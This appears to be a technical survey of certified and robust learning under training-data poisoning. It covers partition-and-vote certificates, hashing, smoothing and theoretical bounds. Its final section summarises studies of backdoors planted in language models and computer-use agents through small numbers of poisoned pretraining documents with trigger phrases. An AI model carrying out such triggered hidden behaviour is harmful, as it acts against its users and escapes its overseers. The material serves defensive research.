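The equivalence between robust and certified learning assumes that the seed is fixed. Gao and colleagues also fix the seed when they define certification, so a claim is about what the learner would predict if trained on altered data with the same seed. The guarantees of Sosnin and colleagues apply to one starting point for the model's parameters and one order of the data. Retraining with a new seed may change a label without any attack, and the claim would still be true.

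When the adversary does not know the seed, random sampling can provide robustness. In Theorem 3.3 of Gao and colleagues, the learner picks √(m/b) training examples at random and trains an ordinary PAC learner on those alone. Each of the b altered examples enters the sample with probability √(m/b)/m. The probability that any of them does is therefore at most

b · √(m/b)/m = √(b/m).

This approaches zero if b grows more slowly than m. The ordinary learner outputs the final predictor, so if that learner is proper, the robust one is too.

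The seed problem shows how much this can help. Suppose the smallest-range learner has 72² = 5,184 trials instead of the earlier 72, and the adversary may replace one. The learner samples 72 trials, and the false one is in the sample with probability 1/72, or about 1.4%. Otherwise the learner outputs the same range as it would have without the attack.

An adversary who knew the seed could replace one of the 72 selected trials and again cause an error at any temperature outside the true range. With the seed fixed, the optimal certificate for every prediction outside the learned range is still 0, so Gao and colleagues offer no certificate with this theorem.

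If the seed is secret, a claim could instead state how many alterations leave the same label the most likely one over all seeds. Changing k of the 5,184 trials affects the sample with probability at most k/72, so it changes the probability of any label by at most k/72. If 98% of seeds lead to a prediction of failure at some temperature, failure keeps a majority as long as 0.98 − k/72 is above 0.5, so a claim of 34 would be true.

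Such a claim describes the learner's behavior over all random seeds and may not apply to the prediction a user receives. At that temperature, 2% of users would be told that the seed will germinate, but the claim of 34 would support the opposite label. The learner would also have to estimate the 98% by training many times, unless it could calculate it directly.

Stability is harder to interpret when the seed is secret, because it depends on how the learner uses the same seed with different data. For instance, a learner could predict 1 for even seeds and 0 for odd seeds, but do the opposite if the adversary changes one training example. It is right half the time on either training set, so an adversary who cannot see the seed gains nothing by changing the data. But the change reverses the prediction for every seed, so instability is 100% even though targeted risk is 50%.

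Chornomaz and colleagues extend the bounds of Observation 2.4 to private randomness, but this example is a counterexample to the lower bound. The lower bound does hold with an extra factor of two, so instability is at most twice the targeted risk. If two training sets give different labels under the same seed, at least one label is wrong, and each set gives a wrong label with probability at most the targeted risk. The example does not affect the upper bound, which their results rely on.

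### Making a private learner safe in public

A learner can use its seed in a way that gives an informed adversary no advantage. Theorem 2 of Chornomaz and colleagues converts any learner that works with private randomness into one that works equally well with public randomness. Let A(S)(x) be the probability that the private learner predicts 1 on input x after training on S. The public learner draws one random number r between 0 and 1, uses it for all inputs and all training sets, and predicts 1 whenever r ≤ A(S)(x).

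For each training set, the new learner predicts 1 with the same probability as the old one. Knowing r doesn't help the adversary. For example, suppose the true label is 1, A(S)(x) is 0.9 on clean data, and attacks within the budget can lower it to 0.7 but no further. The best attack succeeds against the private learner with probability 0.3. An attack can succeed against the public learner only if r is above 0.7, which also has probability 0.3. Whatever r is, the best attack is to push A(S)(x) as far from the true label as possible, so an adversary who knows r learns only whether the attack will succeed.

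The equivalence, applied to the new learner, shows that private robustness is enough for certification. The public learner has the same average targeted risk as the private one, and once r is fixed it can attach optimal certificates to its predictions. In the example, if r is 0.6, no attack within the budget changes the label 1, so the learner can give it a certificate of at least b. If r is 0.8, the label on clean data is still 1, but its optimal certificate is below b.

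The conversion does not increase the average risk over r, but PAC learning also requires a small risk for most individual values of r. To obtain a targeted risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough for the private learner to have risk at most εδ/2 with probability at least 1 − δ/2. A private PAC learner can achieve this, though it may need more examples. So if improper learners are allowed, any class that is robustly learnable with a secret seed is also learnable with a public seed and claims that are always true.

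Fixing r at 1/2 makes the learner deterministic, and it returns the private learner's majority label. An attack changes this to a wrong label only if it makes the private learner wrong at least half the time, so targeted risk at most doubles. The claim of 34 in the seed example, which described a majority of seeds, becomes a true claim about this learner's prediction.

The converted learner may be improper even if the private learner only outputs predictors in the class. Suppose the private learner outputs one of the ranges 0–3, 2–8 and 7–10 with equal probability. With r = 1/2, the converted learner outputs their majority vote, which is outside the class, as shown earlier. Chornomaz and colleagues note that the same construction can make their own main algorithm improper.

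The converted learner remains proper in some cases. For example, when the smallest-range learner trains on random samples from one set of trials, the probability that its range contains a given temperature first rises and then falls as the temperature increases. The points where this probability exceeds r therefore form a single range, apart from isolated trial temperatures. These results don't give a general method for turning a proper private learner into a proper public one. Hanneke and colleagues give proper learners for classes with a finite projection number and leave open the best error rate of proper robust learning.

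## How do known methods prove stability without knowing the right label?

Most known methods prove stability by taking a vote. Many models predict a label for the same test input, and each altered training example can influence only a few of them, so a small attack cannot overturn a large majority. The learner can count the votes without knowing whether the winning label is right. The resulting number is a lower bound on the optimal certificate and takes far less computation than searching through every attack.

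### Partition and vote

Partition and vote confines the influence of each training example to one model. The learner proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the training set into t disjoint parts.
2. It trains one model on each part, with a fixed seed.
3. For a test input x, it outputs the label y′ that receives the most votes.
4. It computes the claim from the lead of y′ over the label in second place.

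Suppose five models learn from separate parts of the seed data, and each predicts the outcome of its own trial closest to the test temperature. At 29 degrees, four models predict germination and one predicts failure. Assume for now that an altered trial stays in its part, so it can change only one vote. After one alteration, germination still leads by at least three votes to two, but two alterations could make it lose three to two. A claim of 1 is therefore true, and the votes alone do not justify a larger one.

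At 30.2 degrees the seed fails to germinate, but in four of the five parts the closest trial may have been just below 30 degrees, where the seed germinated. The vote would then again be four to one for germination. This prediction is wrong, but one alteration still cannot change it, for the same reason as before.

The general proof is just as short. Suppose that k alterations affect at most k parts. Every other part still produces exactly the same model. If y′ received v votes and another label received w, then after the attack y′ has at least v − k votes and the other label has at most w + k. So y′ stays ahead if

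v − k > w + k, that is, k < (v − w)/2.

This argument does not depend on the true label y and holds for any training set, so a learner that makes these claims is a universal certifying learner.

Published formulas for the claim differ slightly. Gao and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.4 that the prediction survives every budget strictly below v − t/2, the number of votes above half. When there are two labels, this equals half the lead. In Proposition 3.5, Hanneke and colleagues divide half the lead minus one by the number of training examples to get a poisoning rate. Levine and Feizi add one vote to the other label if it would win a tie, then round half the lead down. The table shows how many changed models each formula allows for.

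| Votes | Gao and colleagues | Hanneke and colleagues | Levine and Feizi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 if y′ wins ties, otherwise 1 |
| 7 to 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

All these claims are true as long as an alteration affects only one part. When the lead is odd, the formula of Hanneke and colleagues certifies one fewer alteration than it could, because their proof treats half the lead as the number of votes an attacker must change. With a lead of three, half the lead is one and a half, but an attacker must change two votes.

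### Why every learnable class has a certified learner

The proof above shows that partition and vote makes true claims, but a true claim can still be 0. Theorem 3.4 shows that the method is also useful. It states that every PAC learnable class is certifiably learnable, by an improper learner, if the budget b grows more slowly than the number m of training examples.

Gao and colleagues first assume that the adversary cannot reorder the data. The learner cuts the training set into t = √(bm) consecutive parts of √(m/b) examples each and trains a model on each part. An attack reaches at most b parts, a share of b/t = √(b/m). As m/b grows, the parts become larger and the share of affected models shrinks. With a million examples and a budget of 100, there are 10,000 parts of 100 examples, and an attack can affect at most 1% of the models. Fewer parts would make each model more accurate, but an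 attack would reach a larger share of the models.

The rest of the proof bounds the number of wrong votes:

1. Once the parts are large enough, each model has error at most ε/12 with probability at least 1 − ε/12. Among thousands of models, some will have had unlucky samples. But the parts are independent, so with probability at least 1 − δ at most a share ε/6 of the models exceed that error.
2. A randomly chosen model is then wrong on a random test input with probability at most ε/6 + ε/12 = ε/4.
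3. An attack adds at most b/t to the share of wrong votes on any input. For large enough m/b this is at most ε/12, which brings the average share of wrong votes to at most ε/3.
4. If at least a third of the votes were wrong on more than a share ε of inputs, the average would exceed ε/3. So on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs, more than two thirds of the models are right even under attack.
5. On those inputs, the correct label has more than t/6 votes above half. Since b is at most εt/12, the learner can claim at least b.

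Certified correctness at budget b is therefore at least 1 − ε. However, the theorem requires m/b to be at least n², where n is the number of examples the underlying learner needs. If n is 100 and the budget is √m, then m must be at least 100 million, although a better choice of part size lowers this number.

### What changes when the adversary can reorder the data

Splitting the examples into consecutive parts offers no protection if the adversary can change their order. In the seed problem, the adversary could sort the trials by temperature without altering any of them, and each model would then be trained on only a narrow range of temperatures. Inserting one trial at the front would also shift all the others by one place, which could change every part.

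The remedy is to assign each example to a part based only on its content. A hash function turns the content into a number by a fixed rule, and that number determines the part. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values. They also sort the examples within each part before training, so that the original order cannot affect the model.

Gao and colleagues choose the hash function at random. They number the copies of any repeated example and hash each copy together with its number, because identical examples would otherwise all land in the same part. They create 4√(bm) parts and train models only on those with enough examples, because hashing produces parts of unequal size. With high probability, at least a quarter of the parts have enough examples.

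Hashing also changes how many parts one replacement can affect. Suppose that in one of the four parts that predict germination at 29 degrees, the closest trial was a success at 28.6 degrees and the next closest was a failure at 30.2. If the adversary deletes the success, that part's model switches to failure. The adversary can then add a false failure at about 29 degrees, adjusting the temperature slightly so that the example hashes to another of the four parts and switches that model too. This single replacement changes the vote from four to one for germination to three to two against, so the claim of 1 was false.

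Gao and colleagues count each replacement as affecting one part even in the hashed version, where it can affect two, so their claims there can be about twice too large. Requiring k < (v − w)/4 for k replacements corrects this. The theorem still holds, because an attack reaches at most 2b parts instead of b, and a fourfold increase in m/b makes up for that. This correction follows from their construction but is not in their paper.

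Levine and Feizi avoid the problem by counting insertions and deletions separately, so a replacement uses two units of the budget. A label flip also uses two if the hash depends on the label. For attacks that only flip labels, they assign each image to a part without using its label, so each flip affects only one part.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of connected items, where one altered object could affect several parts. The paper defines d_h as the largest number of parts that one altered object can affect under a given hash function. Its hash function places every link and every label in exactly one part, so d_h is 1. For replacements of hashed examples, d_h is 2.

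### Votes among nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour learner uses training examples as votes instead of training separate models. It outputs the most common label among the K training examples closest to the test input. Gao and colleagues calculate this learner's robustness under replacement in Lemma 4.2. It is half the true label's lead, rounded up, if the prediction is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

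Using the predicted label instead of the true one turns the lemma into a certificate. A replacement removes one example and inserts another, but it changes at most one of the K neighbours. It therefore reduces the lead by at most two, without the doubling that hashing causes. If nine neighbours vote seven to two, the claim is 2, as it was for the seed learner that counted all trials within one degree.

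Inserted examples are more dangerous here than for that learner. It kept its old votes when the adversary added new ones, so reversing a seven-to-two vote took six additions. When the number of neighbours is fixed, each example added close to the test input also pushes out the farthest neighbour, so three additions may be enough.

Gao and colleagues tested this learner on MNIST, using all 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For large K, it kept around 80% accuracy when the adversary could choose a new set of 100 training images to replace for each test image. This figure comes from the lemma, so it holds against every such attack. A larger K slightly reduced accuracy on clean data.

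For neural networks they had no such formula, so they tried one attack, which adds copies of the test image to the training data with the network's second-choice label. Networks with high clean accuracy tended to be more vulnerable. Dropout and L2 regularization, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, lowered accuracy under attack. Such an experiment can prove that a prediction is fragile but not that it is stable, because a different attack might succeed where this one failed.

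### Votes over random labels and random samples

In randomized smoothing over labels, the learner considers what it would predict if each training label flipped at random with a fixed probability, and outputs the most likely prediction. A few deliberate flips hardly change the distribution of the resulting noisy training sets.

In a simple version of the argument, suppose there are two labels, the flipping probability is 40%, and 99% of the noisy training sets lead to the label y′. One deliberate flip makes any noisy training set at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as before, so after r flips the probability of the other label is at most 1% × 1.5^r. For nine flips this is about 38%, which leaves y′ in the majority, so a claim of 9 is true whether or not y′ is the correct label. For ten flips the bound passes 50% and no longer guarantees that y′ keeps its majority.

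These claims are certain to be true only if the learner can calculate the probability exactly. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this by using only linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the result of the vote without training on many noisy copies. With other models, a learner usually has to estimate the probability from a sample, so its claims are true only with high probability.

Bagging has the same limitation. It trains each model on a small random sample of the data, and the samples may overlap. The calculation is the same as for the earlier learner that keeps its random sample secret. With 60,000 training examples and samples of 100, a claim of 239 is true if 90% of all possible samples lead to the label y′.

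In practice the learner might train 1,000 models and find that 900 of them predict y′. The share among all possible samples could be lower than 90%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, guarantees with 99.9% confidence that it is at least 84.1%, which lowers the claim to 204. If the learner makes such claims for 10,000 test inputs, up to ten of them can be false on average. The relaxed requirement allows this because it permits a small share of false claims. The strict definition of certified learning requires all the claims to be true at once with probability at least 1 − δ, which 99.9% confidence in each claim does not guarantee.

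Partition and vote needs no such estimate, because the learner trains every model and counts every vote. Levine and Feizi also report larger median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than Jia, Cao and Gong obtained from bagging in 2020.

Noise added during training can play the same role as random labels. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the probability of each outcome, which implies a poisoning certificate. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) analyzes such training more tightly and certifies higher accuracy under poisoning than earlier analyses of the same algorithm. The comparison includes a corrected version of an earlier privacy calculation. These certificates concern the most likely label over the training noise, so they too are certain only if the learner knows the label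 probabilities exactly.

### Results of partition and vote

Levine and Feizi applied partition and vote to neural networks and called the method Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). The table gives some of their results, and its last column shows the attack size at which half of all test images are still correctly labelled and certified. For general attacks, this size is the number of insertions and deletions.

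| Data and attack | Parts | Clean accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Median certified attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, general | 1,200 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 |
| MNIST, general | 3,000 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, general | 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, general | 250 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 50 | 90.89% | 89.06% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 1,000 | 89.02% | 75.83% | 392 |

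With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model is trained on about 20 images and is right only half the time, yet the vote is right on 93% of digits. Photographs are much harder to learn from so few examples. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 reduced both the accuracy and the median certificate, and with 1,000 parts the vote was right on fewer than half of the test images even without an attack. If the adversary replaces images instead of inserting or deleting them, the median certificates of 509 and 9 fall to 254 and 4.

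Certificates against label flips are larger because the learner can trust the images. Levine and Feizi first trained a network on all the images without labels to extract features. Each model in the vote then learned from these features and the labels in its own part of the data. Accuracy therefore fell only slightly as the number of parts grew. With k parts, no certificate can cover more than k/2 label flips, and the version with 50 parts reached this limit for at least half of the test images.

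The clean accuracies in the table show that general certificates reduce accuracy, since ordinary networks correctly label more than 99% of MNIST digits and well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The certificates also require more computation. Training the 3,000 MNIST models takes about 13.5 hours on a single graphics processor, although many models can train in parallel, and each new prediction requires running all 3,000.

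### Looking inside the models

A claim based only on the vote count must allow for the possibility that a single altered example can change any model's prediction. A learner with more information about its models can often make a larger claim. In the five-model example, suppose it takes 3, 5, 6 and 8 label flips to change the predictions of the four models that predict germination. The adversary must change two of them to reverse the majority, which takes at least 3 + 5 = 8 flips. The learner can therefore claim robustness to 7 flips instead of 1.

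Mohgaonkar and colleagues call this method EnsembleCert. With many labels, it has to find the combination of changed votes that requires the fewest flips, which they reduce to a version of the knapsack problem and solve in polynomial time. They calculate how many flips it takes to change each model's vote using the exact certificates described earlier for idealized, infinitely wide networks.

For one such model on CIFAR-10, an ensemble with 10 parts had a median certificate of 219 label flips, compared with 173 for an ensemble with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only correctly classified images. They show that a learner with robust models needs far fewer parts. On CIFAR-10, however, Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models had already reached a higher median of 392, even with misclassified images included. Those models used a different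 type of classifier on the same kind of features.

In some of Mohgaonkar and colleagues' experiments, a single model trained on all the data did better than any voting ensemble. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, one model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble's was zero. Splitting the data makes robustness claims easy to prove, but it can weaken models that would have been robust if trained on all of it.

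Pretrained models can also improve certificates. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) introduces LeFCert, which adapts a pretrained model of images and language to a new task. On CIFAR-FS, a benchmark for learning from a few examples, LeFCert reached 96% certified accuracy at a poisoning size of 3. Judging by the relative gains reported in the paper, DPA reached about 60% and nearest-neighbour voting about 48%. The certificate covers only poisoning of the examples used for adaptation, so users must still trust the data used to train the original model.

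All the certified accuracies above allow the adversary a new attack for every test input. The guarantee can be stronger if one poisoned training set must work against many inputs at once. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) derives a collective certificate of this kind for DPA, which gives the smallest share of test inputs that stay correct under one shared budget. It applies the certificate to text generation by treating each choice of the next token, a word or part of a word, as a classification. For LeFCert, a collective version raised certified accuracy at a poisoning size of 4 from about 90% to 94%. Guarantees for individual inputs are still needed because an adversary who cares about only one input can use the whole budget on it.

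### Bounding the training process

Another group of methods keeps the ordinary training procedure and calculates how much an attack could change its result. A neural network usually learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its parameters to reduce the error on a batch of training examples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks a range of possible values for each parameter through every step.

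Suppose a training step updates one parameter by the average of 100 examples' contributions, each between −1 and 1. Replacing one example changes the average by at most 0.02, so the learner can compute a range that contains the updated parameter however an attacker replaces one example. In the next step, the contributions of the unaltered examples are uncertain too, because they depend on the current parameters. The range therefore tends to widen as training continues.

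At the end of training, the learner has a range for every parameter. If all networks with parameters in these ranges give x the same label, no attack within the budget can change that label. This check doesn't use the true label of x, so the claim is valid even when the prediction is wrong. The claim does depend on the initial parameters, the order of the data and the training settings staying fixed. To find the largest budget it can claim, the learner must repeat the calculation with different budgets.

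The simplest version usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. However, it assumes the worst case for each parameter separately, even though there may be no single attack that is worst for all of them. The ranges can become too wide to certify anything, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues note can happen after only a few steps when there are many classes. Large batches help because each altered example then has less influence. In an experiment with retinal scans, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), an earlier paper on this approach, used batches of 6,000 images, of which the adversary could poison up to 10%.

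Sosnin and colleagues note that partition-and-vote methods give strong guarantees but often take a lot of computation, because the learner must train and run many models. They suggest combining these methods with bounds on gradient training. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do so for finite-width networks, using the bounds to find how many label flips each model in an ensemble can withstand.

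## How much poisoning can robust and certified learners withstand?

Because any robust learner can attach optimal certificates, robust and certified learning are possible under the same poisoning budgets. If the budget b grows more slowly than the number m of training examples, partition and vote makes every PAC learnable class certifiably learnable. If b is a fixed share of m, however small, some classes are not learnable in either sense.

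### Why a fixed share of bad data is too much

Gao and colleagues prove this negative result in Theorem 3.7, using three-dimensional linear classifiers whose decision boundaries are planes through the origin. The inputs lie on two horizontal circles of equal size, one directly above the origin and one directly below. Points on the upper circle are labeled +1 and points on the lower circle are labeled −1, so a horizontal plane separates them.

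Suppose the adversary can flip a share β of the training labels, and the target is on the upper circle. The attack has three steps:

1. Choose a short arc around the target that contains a share β/3 of all inputs.
2. Choose the opposite arc on the lower circle, which is the reflection of the first arc through the origin.
3. Flip the label of every training example in either arc.

With β = 1%, each arc covers 2.4 degrees of its circle, and the adversary flips about 670 labels out of 100,000. A tilted plane through the ends of both arcs fits the altered labels with no errors. The poisoned training set therefore looks exactly like a clean sample from a different distribution, in which the labels in the two arcs are reversed. A PAC learner must do well on every realizable distribution, including that one, so it must learn the reversed labels and get the target wrong.

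Any plane that gives the target its original label also gives that label to at least half of each arc. A proper learner that keeps the target's label therefore has an error of at least β/3 on the distribution it appears to face. An improper learner could keep the original label at only the exact centre of the arc, so the adversary shifts the arc at random, making the target equally likely to be anywhere inside it. A learner with a very small error can keep the original label on only a tiny part of the arc, and the target is unlikely to be there.

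Suppose that β = 1% and that, on every one of these distributions, a learner's error without an attack is at most 0.0016% with probability at least 99.5%. Then on one of them, its targeted risk is at least 90% with probability at least 90%. Whenever the risk is that high, the learner's certified correctness at this budget is at most 10% if all its claims are true. Keeping the seed secret does not help, because the attack does not use the learner's random choices.

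### The best error at a fixed poisoning rate

Theorem 3.7 rules out an error that shrinks to zero, but a learner may still keep its error below some fixed level. For realizable data, Hanneke and colleagues show that the best achievable targeted risk, averaged over training sets, is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension and η is the poisoning rate. Their algorithm, Stable Partition and Vote, is a version of partition and vote that chooses part sizes using only η.

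Suppose the seed problem has 100,000 trials and the adversary may replace 100 of them (0.1%) without changing their order. The algorithm cuts the data into 7ηm = 700 consecutive parts of about 143 trials and trains one model on each with the one-inclusion graph algorithm, an improper method from 1994. After n examples, this method has an average error of at most d/(n + 1), where d is the VC dimension. Temperature ranges have VC dimension 2, so each model has an average error of at most 2/144, or 1.4%.

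On average, then, at most 1.4% of the votes on a random input are wrong. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, the probability that a sixth or more of the votes are wrong is at most six times that average, or about 8.3%. On every other input, the attack can change at most one seventh of the votes, so fewer than a third are wrong after the attack. The targeted risk is therefore at most 8.3%. In general, the bound is 42dη.

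The learner also gets its certificates from the votes. When fewer than a sixth of the 700 votes are wrong, the correct label leads by at least 584 to 116, so the learner can claim to withstand 233 replacements, more than twice the adversary's budget. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to minimize the constants, and a more careful count improves the bound. Replacing 100 trials can produce a wrong majority only if at least 250 votes were already wrong, which has probability at most 3.9%.

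Some of this error is unavoidable. To prove it, Hanneke and colleagues take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way and give each a random label. One input is very common, and each of the others has probability η/2. With 100,000 training examples and η = 0.1%, a rare input appears about 50 times, while the adversary can replace 100 examples. An adversary who targets a rare input can therefore usually relabel every copy of it. The rest of the data contain no information about that input's label, so the learner can do no better than guess.

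This argument gives a lower bound of dη/32, capped at 1%, for every class except the most trivial ones. For temperature ranges at η = 0.1%, the best possible targeted risk in the worst case is therefore between 0.006% and 3.9%. The factor d comes from targeting. According to Gao and colleagues, earlier work had found a learner whose error is only of order η when the adversary does not know the test input.

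### Why the two results do not conflict

The class in the two-circle construction has VC dimension 3. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Stable Partition and Vote keeps its targeted risk below 12.6% on any realizable distribution, including the two circles. Yet by Theorem 3.7, a PAC learner's targeted risk on the two circles approaches 100% once the learner has enough data.

This limit does not apply to Stable Partition and Vote because, at a fixed η, it is not a PAC learner. With ten million examples instead of 100,000, it would train 70,000 models, each still on about 143 examples, so its guaranteed error would not improve. The two-circle attack on 100,000 examples flips about 67 labels, so at most about 67 of the 700 models train on a flipped label, and the rest train on clean data.

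The same caution makes the algorithm miss genuine exceptions. If the labels in the two arcs really were reversed, the vote would be wrong there, because most parts would contain no example from either arc. A learner could avoid such mistakes by picking up rare patterns from a few examples, but then it could also pick up false ones. Gao and colleagues conclude in Remark 3.8 that a learner which resists such attacks must have an error at least proportional to b/m.

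### Linear classifiers on evenly spread inputs

The two-circle construction depends on a distribution chosen to make learning hard. Gao and colleagues instead assume in Theorem 3.10 that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. Their learner is proper and deterministic. Of the linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the sphere's centre, it picks the one with the fewest training errors.

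Suppose an input lies at an angle of 3.6 degrees from the learned boundary. Any classifier that labels it differently has a boundary tilted by at least 3.6 degrees from the learned one, so the two classifiers disagree on at least 3.6/180, or 2%, of the sphere. On the original data, the other classifier mislabels about 2% of the examples and the learned classifier mislabels none. Each replacement can add one error to the learned classifier and remove one from the other, so the adversary must replace about 1% of the data to make their error counts equal. The learner can therefore base its robustness claim on the angle, without knowing the true label.

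The claim must be lowered to allow for sampling error, and it is true only if the training set is representative, meaning that every classifier's training error is within some small ε of its true error. The learner is therefore certifying for most training sets but is not universal. Gao and colleagues subtract εm/2 from the claim, which is slightly too little because their proof measures the angle from the true boundary. Allowing for the error of the learned boundary doubles the amount to εm.

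In many dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to any boundary through its centre, at a typical angle of about 1/√d radians. Most inputs can therefore withstand a budget of order m/√d. With a budget of cm/√d and enough data, certified correctness is at least about 1 − 5c. In 100 dimensions, for example, the learner can certify correct labels for about 99% of inputs when the adversary replaces 0.02% of the data. The proof sets ε at two parts in a million in this case, which would require more than ten trillion examples by the usual estimate of d/ε².

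Theorem 3.11 shows that a proper PAC learner cannot withstand a poisoning budget much larger than m/√d. The adversary tilts the true boundary until it passes through the target, tilts it again by the same angle, and flips every training label between the original boundary and the final one. A proper learner that labels the target correctly would have to contradict the flipped labels on at least half of that region. With a budget of 20m/√d, this attack raises the targeted risk to at least 99%. In 10,000 dimensions, that budget is 20% of the data, while Theorem 3.10 guarantees 99% certified correctness only when at most 0.002% is poisoned. Both bounds scale as m/√d, but their constants differ by a factor of about 10,000.

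Without an assumption about the distribution, proper learning has much weaker guarantees. The proper learner of Hanneke and colleagues must match the vote wherever fewer than 1/(2d) of the models disagree with it. The models must be very accurate to agree this closely, but the learner must also split the data into more parts, which leaves each model with fewer examples. The resulting bound on targeted risk is 20d³η. The table compares the guarantees for linear classifiers of VC dimension 100.

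| Learner and inputs | Bound on targeted risk | η = 0.02% | η = 0.001% | η = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper, evenly spread inputs, enough data | about 5√d·η | 1% | 0.05% | 0.000005% |
| Improper, any realizable distribution | 42dη | 84% | 4.2% | 0.0004% |
| Proper, any realizable distribution | 20d³η | none | none | 2% |

The known lower bound for proper learners grows only linearly in d, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether the d³ factor is necessary.

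### When no predictor is perfect

In the agnostic setting, even the best predictor in the class has some error, written OPT. In the simplest case, the learner sees m tosses of a biased coin, some altered by the adversary, and must predict one more toss that the adversary already knows. For a fair coin, OPT is 50%, because no predictor can do better than chance.

Suppose the learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next toss will be whichever side came up more often. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so the adversary can usually produce the wrong majority by altering 100 tosses, or 1% of the data. This raises the learner's error from 50% to about 98%.

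Hanneke and colleagues show that every deterministic learner has this weakness. A sensible learner predicts heads if all the tosses were heads and tails if all were tails. As the coin's bias moves from always tails to always heads, the probability that the learner predicts heads rises or falls continuously between 0 and 1, starting at 0 and ending at 1, so at some bias it is exactly one half. At that bias, a theorem by Michel Talagrand implies that almost any sequence of tosses can be turned into one that leads to the opposite prediction by changing at most √m tosses, up to a logarithmic factor. The adversary can therefore force an error almost every time, although OPT is at most 50%.

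For a deterministic learner, then, the error under attack can be at least twice OPT even if the attacker's budget grows only slightly faster than √m. Limiting the attacker to a budget that grows more slowly than m therefore no longer guarantees an error close to OPT. Hanneke and colleagues also give a deterministic learner whose error is at most C·OPT plus a term of order dη, for a constant C.

Randomizing the learner removes the factor in front of OPT. Suppose the learner picks 101 of the 10,000 tosses at random and predicts their majority. Altering 100 tosses changes only about one of those 101 on average, while the majority usually leads by several tosses. For the fair coin, the attack raises the error from 50% to about 58%. Chornomaz and colleagues show that a sample of about 1/η tosses keeps the excess error (the error minus OPT) to order √η.

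No learner can do much better on coins. If its excess error on clean data is below √η, it must almost always predict tails when the coin's bias (its probability of heads) is 1/2 − √η, and heads when the bias is 1/2 + √η. The learner's probability of predicting heads therefore rises from near 0 to near 1 over an interval of length 2√η, so somewhere in that interval a change of about η in the bias changes this probability by about √η. The adversary chooses a coin with that bias and alters about a fraction η of the tosses, so that the data look like tosses of a slightly different coin.

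For a class of VC dimension d, Chornomaz and colleagues use d coins. Only about m/d of the m training tosses belong to the target coin, and the adversary can direct all of its corruptions at them. This raises the effective poisoning rate to dη and the excess error to order √(dη). They draw the coins' biases at random, so tosses of the other coins reveal nothing about the target coin.

For a finite class, their matching learner chooses a predictor at random with probability proportional to e^(−λL), where L is the predictor's training error and λ controls how strongly the learner favours accuracy. With 1,000 predictors and η = 0.01%, their formula sets λ at about 263. A predictor whose training error is one percentage point higher than another's is then about 14 times less likely to be chosen. An attack within the budget changes any predictor's probability by a factor of at most 1.054. For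 infinite classes, the learner first reduces the class to a finite list, using a random sample small enough that it probably contains no altered examples.

The resulting excess error is of order √(dη) up to logarithmic factors. The constant in the proved upper bound is so large that the bound falls below 10% only if dη is below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. More data would not remove the dependence on η, because for every learner, Chornomaz and colleagues find one fixed distribution on which the lower bound holds for infinitely many sample sizes. When OPT is close to zero, the deterministic guarantee of C·OPT plus order dη can be better, because dη is smaller than √(dη).

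These rates hold even if the adversary knows the seed, because of the conversion from private to public randomness. Once the seed is fixed, the learner is deterministic, and the adversary can almost always fool it at some bias. But that bias depends on the seed, and the distribution is fixed before the learner draws the seed. With a public seed, the learner can also attach optimal certificates, so the same rates apply to certified learning.

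### How much data can real attackers poison?

Whether the theorems are encouraging depends on how an attacker's budget grows with the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on up to about 260 billion tokens. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

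In the terms used here, the budget stays at about 250 while m grows, so η approaches zero. Certified learners exist at such budgets for every PAC learnable class, but an ordinary training procedure need not be one of them. For instance, a single false report still makes the smallest-range learner err. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the larger amount of clean data.

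Targeted risk also averages over inputs from the clean distribution, where a rare trigger phrase almost never appears. A learner could therefore have a very low targeted risk and still be vulnerable on every prompt that contains the trigger. But a certificate computed for a particular prompt applies to that prompt however rare it is.

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviors and did not check whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models that carry out tasks on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, then applied clean post-training. When the trigger was ordinary text, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, performed the attacker's action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With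 a rare string as the trigger, it did so on 10.5%.

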